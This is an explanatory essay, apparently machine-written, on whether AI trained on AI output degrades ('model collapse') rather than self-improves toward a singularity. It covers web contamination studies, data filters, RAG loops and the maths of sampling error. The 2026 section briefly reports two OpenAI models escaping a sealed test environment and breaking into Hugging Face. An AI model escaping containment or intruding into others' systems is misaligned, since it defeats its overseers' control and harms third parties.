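# The "opposite of the singularity" argument: would AI systems trained on their own output get worse instead of better?

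## Two opposite predictions about AI that learns from AI

The "opposite of the singularity" argument is that AI systems will get worse as they learn from the output of earlier AI systems. In this picture, programs fill the web with text, later programs learn from that text, and each round starts from a poorer copy of what people once wrote. The better-known prediction, the singularity, is that AI will help build better AI, which will build something better still, until machines far surpass human intelligence. Writers have compared the two predictions since about 2023, when chatbots came into wide use, and both still have defenders at the end of 2026.

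### How a model's output becomes training data

A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They collect an enormous amount of writing, give the program a passage from it, and have it predict what comes next. They then slightly adjust the program's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the actual next piece of text more probable. After enough repetitions, the program can also write by predicting a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. The weights stay fixed after training unless developers train the program again, so talking to a chatbot does not change them.

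Much of the writing that AI learns from comes from the web, through collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of millions of public sites. Prospect's *What happens when AI trains itself?* (2023) describes a ranking of the contributing sites in which Wikipedia came second and a repository of pirated books came 190th. A personal blog with twenty years of opinions came 42,458th and supplied 0.0003 per cent of the text. Neither Google nor Facebook had asked the blogger for permission. A collection this large includes a great deal of text that nobody has looked at, and some of its contents may now come from chatbots.

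A toy example shows what could go wrong. Suppose people have written 100 sentences that begin "The bird in the garden was a", and 60 end in "sparrow", 30 in "robin", 9 in "crow" and 1 in "hoopoe". A model that learned perfectly from these sentences would give the four endings probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent. This full list of possible outputs and their probabilities is the model's distribution. "Hoopoe" is in the tail, the part of the distribution that holds the rare items. Suppose the model then writes 100 sentences of its own. Training data produced by a model, like these sentences, is called synthetic data. The chance that none of them ends in "hoopoe" is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, and developers train a second model on the new sentences alone, its training data will contain no examples of "hoopoe".

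A generation is one such round, in which a model learns, writes, and passes its writing to a successor. A self-training loop is a chain of generations. Researchers call degradation along this chain "model collapse", though they define the term in several ways. The toy case makes the important assumption that the second model is trained on none of the human sentences.

A model's output can enter a later model's training data by accident, when someone publishes a chatbot's answer and a developer later collects it, or on purpose, when a developer uses a model to write training text. Prospect cites a forecast by Epoch, a research group, that AI companies might run out of high-quality human text as soon as 2026, and asks why they shouldn't have ChatGPT write billions of training texts. Unlike with accidental reuse, a developer who generates text deliberately can choose which of it to keep.

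### Better machines that design better machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the case for runaway AI improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

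"Unquestionably" is too strong even if one accepts the premises. They imply a series of ever better machines, but such a series can level off. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the gains would be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total would never exceed 2. To predict an explosion, one must also assume that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

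Good's loop also depends on machines designing their successors. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to predict. His argument doesn't require a machine to learn from text its predecessor wrote.

The term "singularity" came into general use through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who addressed a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's passage and adds that once intelligence greater than ours drives progress, progress will include creating "still more intelligent entities" on "a still-shorter time scale". Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working. (John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier,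 in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recorded, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress.) Vinge listed several ways this could happen, including computers that "wake up", networks that "wake up" together with their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The usual term today for the process that Good and Vinge described is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which is then better at building the next.

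Vinge also tried to imagine a future without the singularity. In it, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because engineers cannot automate the design work needed for further progress. People have some very powerful machines but cannot improve them further, and the result is a golden age that is also "an end of progress". This scenario is a plateau, and neither Vinge nor Good considered that each generation of machines might be worse than the last.

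### Photocopies of photocopies

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang supplied the image that most later versions of the idea use. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), published that February, begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, workers there copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy every room was labelled 14.13. The machine had compressed its scan to save space, and because the three labels were similar, it stored only one and printed it three times. The copied labels were crisp, so there was no smudge to warn readers of the error.

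Chiang proposed that a language model is to the web what that copy is to the plan. It keeps the gist, discards most of the detail, and fills the gaps with something plausible, so its inventions read as smoothly as its facts. The more model-written text people publish online, he wrote, "the more the Web becomes a blurrier version of itself". He compared training on that text to repeatedly resaving a JPEG image or making photocopies of photocopies.

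In the essay, Chiang raises the best objection to his own comparison. The most compact way to store a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which can then reproduce every sum in the file and any other sum. If a model compressed its data by finding the rules in this way, nothing would be lost by copying its output, because that output would be correct wherever the rules applied. Chiang set this objection aside because GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, got only about ten per cent of five-digit sums right and apparently failed to carry the 1. Later models don't have that limitation, so his reason no longer holds. The objection still doesn't apply to matters without a rule, such as which birds visited a garden.

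Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep chatbot text out of the training data for GPT-4, which had not yet been released. He also proposed a test of his view, which was whether a company would be willing to train a new model on an old model's output. If models began to produce text as good as their input, he wrote, the comparison with compression would "no longer be applicable", though he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough.

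A few months later Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, announced a paper he had written with several colleagues on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. It reported the first experiments called "model collapse", which a later section covers. Anderson wrote that a model trained on Mozart would produce something a bit like Mozart without the sparkle, which he called Salieri. He then asked what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like if the next model trained on Salieri, and so on. Just as people had strewn the oceans with plastic, he wrote, "we're about to fill the Internet with blah". He expected firms that had already collected their data to have an advantage, and he acknowledged that Chiang had made the point about copies first.

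Human composers learn from earlier composers too, and music has not decayed into noise, so learning from predecessors cannot be enough to cause the decline in Anderson's Mozart example. Composers also hear their music played, see audiences leave when they dislike it, and pick up tunes from elsewhere, while the machine in the example has only the previous machine's scores.

The phrase "opposite of the singularity" has no documented author. The nearest wording is in Will Foran's short, undated note *chatGPT inverted singularity*, which contrasts two predictions. In one, AI improves itself in a positive feedback loop. In the other, which Foran calls "the inverse singularity", models trained on the internet keep taking in their own output and amplify its noise. The note also gives a reason the recycled text could be better training material than the original. People who post a chatbot's answer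 on a programming forum often test and correct it first, and those corrections fall exactly where the model was weak. But people who write with these tools may also start to write like them, and fresh human text would then be less of a remedy than it appears, because it would already resemble the models' output.

Two other pieces show how small a change can turn the optimistic prediction into the pessimistic one, or the reverse. Andy Brice, a software developer who blogs at Successful Software, retells the optimistic version, in which models help people create knowledge that trains better models. He then replaces that knowledge with the bulk marketing copy he expects people to generate, and ends with an internet where it is almost impossible to tell what is true. In *The Text Singularity*, an essay Reason published just before the release of GPT-4, chatbots write every possible text while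 other programs, "cullbots", discard the rubbish. The cullbots start from the features of writing that people have thought worth keeping, and readers' choices refine the selection. Machine text feeds on machine text with little human involvement, yet the library improves. No computer could carry this out, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 100 words, far too many to store or sort. But unlike the photocopier, the process in the essay selects among the copies, and that selection can add information that the writing program did not have.

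### The two predictions in 2026

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk posted his agreement with Altman. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman has a milder event in mind than the sudden break described in older literature. He expects a gradual transformation that begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Under that definition, almost any new ability can count as confirmation. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) quotes him in December as placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity" and calling for limits on how far and how fast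 recursive self-improvement may go. This change of date shows that he was not relying on a measurement.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered the July claim within a week, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say Vinge's concept has two parts, recursion and superiority to human intelligence, and argue that current systems show neither. On recursion, they argue that the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the exploit because its weights are fixed. To make it smarter, OpenAI would need another training run, with human-curated data, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. On superiority, they argue that human and machine intelligence do not lie on one scale, since machines far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do.

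Their point about weights is correct, but it answers only part of the claim. Good's recursion requires one machine to help make the next, not to alter itself while running. Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them, always inside a process that people start. So a loop already exists that includes people, and the dispute is over how much of the work they still do. If developers now train models on data that other models generated, they evidently consider some of it good enough, which Chiang said would be evidence against his photocopier comparison. Riemer and Peter also don't expect decline. They write that the systems "are getting better", so their position is closer to Vinge's plateau than to Foran's inversion.

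Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* states the prediction of decline in its strongest form. The article, published in April 2026 on a site for electronics hobbyists, relies on a mathematical paper by Hector Zenil. It argues that a model that adjusts itself to its own output will converge on "a kind of statistical singularity" instead of the promised one. The text is more modest than the "inevitable" in the title, since it says that models need a continuing supply of outside, human-made data "to prevent such a collapse", which implies that the supply would prevent it.

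Some of the site's readers objected. One pointed out that a trained model left alone works as well next year as it does today, and that if a training run goes wrong, the developers can delete the result and restore the previous version. Others replied that a model that is never updated becomes outdated, and that if people must choose the data to keep its output sensible, it is unclear whether the intelligence is the model's or theirs. Another reader agreed that a model needs something outside itself to keep it accurate but saw no reason why that had to be human, since sensors or proof-checking software could also do it.

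### The argument, step by step

None of these writers sets the reasoning out in full. Put together from their versions, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machine-written text enters the training data of later systems.
2. A model trained on another model's output loses information, and the losses add up.
3. Nothing in the process restores the lost information.
4. AI could improve itself only through this process.

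So later systems get worse, and there is no singularity.

The two halves of the conclusion rest on different premises. Premises 1 to 3 are about decline, and all three could be true even if the singularity came about in another way, for instance through machines that design better chips or better training methods, as Good had in mind. Premise 4 rules out the other ways, and is the premise people state least often. Foran and Hackaday both infer "the model does not improve itself" directly from "the model trains on its own output", as though the two loops were the same.

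Even if all four premises hold, "get worse" is slightly too strong, because developers can keep the old model, as Hackaday's reader observed. If every successor turned out inferior, a sensible company would keep selling the last good one, and the public would see a model that stopped improving and knew less and less about recent events. The systems in use would get worse only if developers missed the damage or accepted it for the sake of more current knowledge. They could plausibly miss it, given how well Chiang's floor plan passed for a good copy.

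The argument divides into two versions at premise 3. In the strong version, decline is inevitable whenever models learn from models, because the losses always outweigh the gains. In the weak version, decline happens unless something prevents it. Two kinds of prevention were mentioned earlier. One is fresh data from outside the loop, such as new human writing or measurements. The other is an external check, which tests outputs without relying on the model's own evaluation. Examples are a proof checker, a program that either runs or crashes, and an experiment. Both versions predict decline in a closed loop, meaning a self-training loop with neither fresh data nor an external check, but they disagree about loops that have at least one of them.

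Most of the writers hold the weak version, including some whose headlines suggest the strong one. Foran says the models will degrade if "unchecked". Chiang names a condition under which his comparison would no longer hold. The Tom's Guide headline *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* also promises a simple fix. Anderson's post comes closer to the strong version, describing "irreversible defects" and an effect that he calls universal.

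A single self-training loop that keeps improving would refute the strong version, but even many such loops would not refute the weak one. The useful questions about the weak version are practical: how much machine text gets into the data, how quickly the losses build up, and what it takes to stop them. Even if the weak version is true, it would not prevent a singularity for anyone who has the means to stop those losses.

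## How much machine-written text reaches the training data

Premise 1 holds only if people publish a lot of machine-written text and that text remains after developers process the web into training data. Several research groups measured how much was published in 2026. There is less evidence about how much remains after processing, and most of it comes from public data collections, because the companies with the strongest models seldom disclose what they train on.

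### Four counts of AI text on the web

Few web pages are labelled with who or what wrote them, so researchers rely on detectors, programs that estimate from word choice and sentence structure whether a model wrote a text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The researchers ran a detector on about 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the share was 35 per cent.

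A larger study of the same archive produced a higher estimate. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots and estimated that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

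In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new pages. They sampled addresses from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, and used the oldest saved copy of each. By mid-2025, their detector classed about 35 per cent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, and counted a site as machine-written only if a model had written most of its prose with little human input. The study used 15 pages from each site. By this stricter standard, 20.9 per cent of the sites sampled from Common Crawl in the first seven months of 2026 were machine-written, compared with 2.0 per cent in late 2022.

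### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages, because the web still includes pages written before ChatGPT existed. If about a quarter of the pages in Pew's last sample were new, a 35 per cent share among those alone would produce an overall share of about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Pew reported. The 35 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, though. Pew notes in its methodology that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random selection.

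The age effect also means that the overall share can keep rising after the share among new pages has levelled off. Visokay and colleagues cite work by Graphite, a marketing firm, which found that the AI share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. During the same period, the share across the whole archive rose faster than before as new pages were added.

The studies also differ in what they count. Pew, Visokay and Dolezal all include human writing that a model has edited. He and Govindan exclude it. To test this, they had models polish the pages of 328 human-written sites, and their method misjudged at most three of those sites in any trial. The difference matters a good deal for the argument about decline, because edited human writing can still contain new observations. Someone who saw a hoopoe in the garden and had a chatbot tidy up the description has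 still added a first-hand observation to the web.

Then there are the detectors' mistakes, which can push a count in either direction. Take 1,000 English pages, of which 200 contain AI text. In benchmark tests, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught about 72 per cent of fully AI-written English. It also flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text to find. At those rates it would flag 144 of the 200 AI pages and 36 of the 800 human ones, which makes 180 pages, or 18 per cent. To recover the true share, one subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divides by the difference between the two detection rates:

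(0.18 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045) = 0.20

Visokay and colleagues built this kind of correction into a statistical model, with separate error rates for different languages, page lengths and types of site. The correction matters most for pages that mix English with another language. The detector flagged 28.5 per cent of such pages from before 2022, so a raw count of flagged pages would be badly wrong.

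Pew used the same detector as Visokay and colleagues, but without a correction, and found AI text on 10 per cent of English pages. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8 per cent, and the gap is hard to explain. If the detector also missed 28 per cent of the AI text in Pew's sample, correcting for that would raise Pew's figure to only about 14 per cent. Differences in method must account for the rest. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew's researchers tested all the body text of each page. The two teams also used different methods to choose the threshold for flagging text as AI-written. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, a tenth to a third is a fair range for English.

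None of these samples covers the whole internet. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login or on sites that block it, which excludes much of social media. Detectors also work poorly on very short posts. He and Govindan call their figures lower bounds because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models.

### From the web to a training set

Machine-written text may make up a different share of the training data than of the web, because developers discard most of the web. He and Govindan, for example, began with 50 million archived pages and applied rules that developers use to prepare training data. They removed pages that were not in English, too short, badly formed or mostly duplicated, which left about 21 per cent.

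The selection of text starts with crawling, and many site owners now tell crawlers to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text that a filter has rated as educational. More than 20 per cent of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that site owners had blocked Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025. Newer snapshots therefore miss some of the sources that used to supply good text. If people still write most of what those sites publish, the blocking raises the AI-written share of what remains.

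Simple rules then remove pages that are in the wrong language, repeat themselves or have too few ordinary words. These rules catch most gibberish, but not all of it. Some site owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense, and Common Crawl captured 53 of its pages in 2025. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced one of them into FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The page includes the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and the language filter classified the page as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. When the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters, 3 per cent of the archived maze pages got through.

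These rules catch little of the text that modern chatbots write, because it isn't gibberish. He and Govindan applied them to every page before running their detector, and more than a fifth of the remaining sites were still mostly machine-written. They don't report the share without the rules, so the rules may have lowered it somewhat.

Removing duplicates helps even less. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90 per cent of their runs of 20 consecutive words. That test would catch exact copies, like the photocopies in Chiang's comparison. But when a thousand people ask a chatbot the same question, it words each answer differently, so the answers can all pass.

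Many developers then apply a quality filter, and this step may favour AI text because some filters are trained to treat model output as good writing. In the method that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes, developers collect examples of good writing, train a small program to tell them apart from ordinary web pages, score every page with it and keep the top fraction. According to *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French models, the good examples for one widely used filter were machine-written instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *MiniCPM4* (2025) included machine-written textbook passages among its good examples, and *GneissWeb* (2025) also used synthetic text.

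Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects such filters' scores. They had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. All three filters they tested scored the rewritten pages higher on average. Depending on the filter, between 5 and just over 7 per cent of pages went from rejected to accepted.

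*Web Crawler Restrictions* also reports that the share of FineWeb text rated as educational rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since, so the loss of blocked sites has not lowered quality by that measure. But the measure is one of the filters that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested, and their result casts doubt on it, because some of the rise could come from chatbots writing ordinary content in an encyclopaedic tone.

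### Which text developers count most

After filtering, developers decide how much of each source to use, and they can cut the AI share substantially through this choice. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site highly if many important sites link to it. In August 2026, 11.6 per cent of pages on the best-connected sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, contained AI text, compared with 27.5 per cent on the least connected, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The difference between types of address was even larger. AI text appeared on 29.5 per cent of .com pages but only about 6 per cent of pages on .edu and .gov addresses, which belong mainly to American universities and government bodies.

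A developer who favours reference works, universities and public bodies would therefore take in less than half as much AI text as one who samples the web evenly, though every group of sites contained some. The benefit is smaller if the developer selects by a quality score instead, because any small business can now use a chatbot to write in the style that scores well.

Old snapshots dilute the AI text further. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 11 per cent of pages contained AI text in January 2025. FineWeb draws on many years of snapshots, the latest from June 2025, and the share was close to zero in those from before 2022. Pages containing AI text should therefore make up well under a tenth of the whole collection, unless the filters keep them at a much higher rate than other pages.

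Some companies also buy printed books, many of which are older than any chatbot. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies buy up old books in bulk"), published in July 2026, retells an investigation by the news site 404 Media. ISBNdb, a book-data company, buys used books for AI developers in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy what is left. ISBNdb advertises that books printed before 2022 cannot be contaminated in this way. That is true and a real selling point, but it may not be the buyers' main reason. Books are good training text regardless, and an American judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully scan purchased books for training but had infringed copyright by downloading pirated copies.

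### People choose and edit what they post

The toy example with the garden birds assumed that a model's sentences went straight into the next model's training data. In practice, people select and edit model output before posting it on the web. They ask again when an answer is poor, delete paragraphs, correct mistakes and publish little of what remains. Foran made this point about programming forums. The model output that reaches the web can therefore be better than the raw output.

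How much selection improves the text depends on what people select for. He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites, do less to attract returning visitors, and often share an owner with other such sites. Commercial tools can now build an entire site from a short description. An owner who publishes hundreds of pages this way probably reads few of them and keeps the ones that attract clicks, whether or not they are accurate.

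Dolezal and colleagues looked for such effects in the text itself. They had a model extract factual claims from their sampled pages and paid 50 people to check them. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a small effect, but they should have seen a large increase in errors. They did find a loss of variety. AI pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, although the averages were only 0.07 and 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical. Even people who select AI text carefully would not prevent this, because they cannot see that thousands of others have chosen something similar.

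### Synthetic data made on purpose

Developers also deliberately add machine-written text to the training data, which makes premise 1 true. Two common forms are web pages rephrased by a model and textbook-style lessons written by a model.

*IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes training data that mixed web pages, code, mathematics and PDFs with Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks. The developers scored both the web pages and the textbooks for quality from 0 to 5, and set a lower bar for the textbooks. A web page needed more than 2.75 to enter the first stage of training and more than 3.2 to enter the second, while a textbook needed only 2.0 and then 2.3.

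Other developers keep most of their basic training data free of text they generated themselves. The main training mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model whose developers publish their data, has 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of what they call "natural data", such as web pages, academic papers and code. A later stage uses 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent as many, and combines the best of the earlier data with exercises in mathematics, programming and following instructions. A web page counts as natural even if a chatbot wrote it, because the term describes how the developers obtained the text.

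Recipes like these show that developers expect synthetic text to help, but a finished model's test scores cannot show how much it did. Measuring that requires training two models in the same way, with synthetic text in only one model's data. Even this comparison would cover only one generation, while the predicted decline builds up over many.

Deliberate use of machine-written text differs from accidental contamination in the order of the steps. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects had models rephrase only pages that had already passed the filter. Rewriting therefore could not help a poor page pass. With accidental contamination, the text has already been rewritten when it reaches the filter, so only the polished version is checked.

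Rephrasing is also less likely to lose information than writing from scratch. A model that rewords a page about hoopoes takes the facts from the page and supplies only the wording. But a model that writes a textbook on garden birds from memory can include only the birds it learned about, in roughly the proportions it learned, so the argument about copies applies much more to the textbook.

### A faster loop through AI search

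AI text can also feed back into AI answers without any training. Many chatbots now search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If someone publishes such an answer as an article, the chatbot may find that article the next time someone asks. A loop through training takes at least months, but this one can close as soon as a search tool finds the new page.

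Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reported early results on this loop in June 2026, and Druck and Smith (2026) published the full study, *RAG Collapse*, in August. Both researchers work for Graphite, which advises companies on how to appear in AI search results and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They wrote some questions and adapted others from Google search keywords, then collected the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI search cited in reply. In each round, a model wrote ten answers from its sources and expanded one or more of them into articles. The researchers then added these articles to the sources for the next round or replaced the sources with them.

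The researchers used two types of question. Comparison questions, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same people or things. Advice questions counted as collapsed when every pair of answers the researchers sampled said the same thing in different words. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed by the end for one OpenAI model.

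| Design | What happens in each round | Comparison questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | The model's own articles replace all sources | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | One of the model's articles replaces one original source | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | One article joins the original sources, and a search tool picks passages from the pool | 77.2% | 75.4% |

Of all 1,528 runs, which also included models from Google and Anthropic, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. The answers kept their variety in a control without any of the model's own articles. The figures for advice exaggerate the effect, because 21 to 32 per cent of those questions already had matching answers at the start, against only 2 or 3 per cent of comparison questions.

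The content of the answers also changed. At first, all ten answers about the best video games of all time included *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did. When the researchers ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained in the answers each time. As with the hoopoe, what was lost depended partly on chance.

Collapse came quickly because the model cited its own articles 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.4 per cent for other AI-written pages and 7.4 per cent for human-written ones. Its articles answered the questions more directly, but that explains only part of the difference. Among sources that scored full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own almost three times as often as the others.

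This preference also limits what the study implies about the web today. About 40 per cent of the original sources for the comparison questions were already AI-written, yet hardly any of those questions had collapsed before the model's own articles were added, so AI authorship alone was evidently not enough to cause collapse. The simulations also leave out whatever else people would publish in the meantime, as Druck and Smith acknowledge, and they do not test whether one company's model favours articles from another's. OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that they keep improving their systems, which neither confirms nor rules out the effect. For a question with one correct answer, such as who won a match, users want all ten answers to be the same.

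However, Druck and Smith estimate that 42.7 per cent of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were AI-written, up from 38.9 per cent in January. If retrieving such pages narrows a model's answers, the damage would be easier to undo than damage from training, since the model's weights do not change and a search company can stop retrieving the pages. But if people publish the narrower answers, later crawls will collect them as training data.

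### How far premise 1 holds

Machine-written text enters the training data of later systems. Developers add some of it on purpose, ordinary filters let fluent AI text through, and at least one page of nonsense ended up in a widely used collection. Several companies now use chatbot text as a model of good writing, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that companies would keep it out, as Chiang predicted for GPT-4.

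Developers can still train models on human text, whereas the toy example assumed that each model trains only on the previous one's output. In the August 2026 snapshot, about three-quarters of pages contained no AI text, and developers still have the older snapshots and the books. If the AI share of the archive kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would pass half in late 2029. The human text collected earlier would still exist then, and a later section examines how well it protects models from getting worse over many generations.

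## Why a copy of a copy loses information

Premise 2 is that a model trained on another model's output loses information, and that the losses add up. A perfect copy of a perfect copy is still perfect, so the premise holds only if errors recur in every generation. Simple mathematical cases show which errors recur and how fast they add up.

### What a perfect copy would do

Developers train a language model using a penalty, called the loss, for each prediction. The loss is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. In the garden-bird example, the four endings had probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, from "sparrow" down to "hoopoe". With logarithms to base 2, a model with these probabilities has a loss of 0.74 bits when the answer is "sparrow" and 6.64 bits when it is "hoopoe". Its average loss over all four endings, weighted by probability,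 is 1.34 bits. A model that gives all four birds equal chances has a loss of 2 bits every time.

Let Q be the distribution that produced the training text, and R the distribution of the successor. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the text is. Here it is 1.34 bits, and no successor can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖R) is the extra loss from predicting with R when the text follows Q. For the model with equal chances, it is 0.66 bits. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

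In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) conclude from this formula that there is no reason to expect a successor that only imitates its predecessor to get better, and that a perfect imitator doesn't get worse either. This counts against both predictions about AI. Hackaday's article relied on Zenil's mathematics to claim that decline is inevitable, but this paper describes its thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem".

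*Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues for a much stronger conclusion, that every language model that writes one word after another will collapse if each generation learns only from the last one's text. In the proof, each generation's probabilities equal those of its training text plus error terms that are never negative and that accumulate over the generations. The terms are zero only for an exact copy, which no real model achieves. However, the terms are never negative because of the notation, since any set of probabilities without zeros can be written in this form, even those of a model that has moved back towards the original. The damage after a given number of generations therefore depends on what the errors are and how large they are.

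### Where the errors come from

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) name three sources of error. The paper is the journal version of the work Anderson announced on Light Blue Touchpaper.

They consider sampling the main source of error. Sampling error can remove "hoopoe" in the bird example, and it disappears as the sample grows towards infinity.

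A model may also be unable to represent the data. Suppose someone measures the heights of adults and toddlers, which form two humps, and fits a single bell curve to them. The curve will peak at a height that hardly anyone has, however many people are in the sample. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next generation copies a single bell curve, which it can represent perfectly.

The last source of error listed is imperfect training. The procedure that adjusts the weights reaches some solutions more easily than others, so it can miss the best one even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

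The way a model chooses words adds a further error. Developers often set models to favour likely words, which makes the text more predictable. One common way is to adjust the temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.9, "hoopoe" falls from 1 per cent to 0.66 per cent. If each successor learns the new probabilities perfectly and also writes at T = 0.9, the shift compounds. After ten generations, "sparrow" has risen to about 88 per cent and "hoopoe" has fallen to about 7 in a million.

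This calculation involves no sampling error, so generating more text would not help. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of loops, any temperature other than 1 eventually ruins the model unless enough outside data is added. Temperatures below 1 shrink the output to a small set of items, while temperatures above 1 flatten it until a large set of items are all equally likely.

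Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured how much the writing method matters. They had two small language models continue passages from Wikipedia, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this up to generation 9. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts them. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so lower is better. The table shows the results for three writing methods.

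| How the model chose each word | SmolLM2, start | SmolLM2, generation 9 | GPT-2, start | GPT-2, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with its own probabilities (T = 1) | 13.4 | 14.8 | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| At random, with T = 0.9 | 13.4 | 23.7 | 29.2 | 44.6 |
| Always the likeliest word | 13.4 | 90.2 | 29.3 | 82.7 |

SmolLM2, the newer model, hardly declined at T = 1, as the temperature calculation suggests. GPT-2 did worse at T = 1 than at T = 0.9. By generation 9, its text at T = 1 was more varied than human writing and very unlike it. A likely explanation is that GPT-2 gave too much probability to nonsense, so favouring likely words at T = 0.9 removed some errors along with the rare words.

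Shumailov and colleagues generated the text for their language-model experiment with beam search, which looks for a highly probable passage instead of drawing words at random. In tests by Drayson and colleagues, beam search did almost as much damage as always choosing the most likely word. The decline in the Shumailov experiment is therefore partly due to a bias from beam search, which is not among the three errors on the list.

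### A die that loses its faces

A die can illustrate sampling error. Suppose someone rolls a fair die N times, makes a new die whose probabilities match the results, throws the old one away, and repeats this with the new die. This corresponds to replacement, a training loop that uses only the newest synthetic data.

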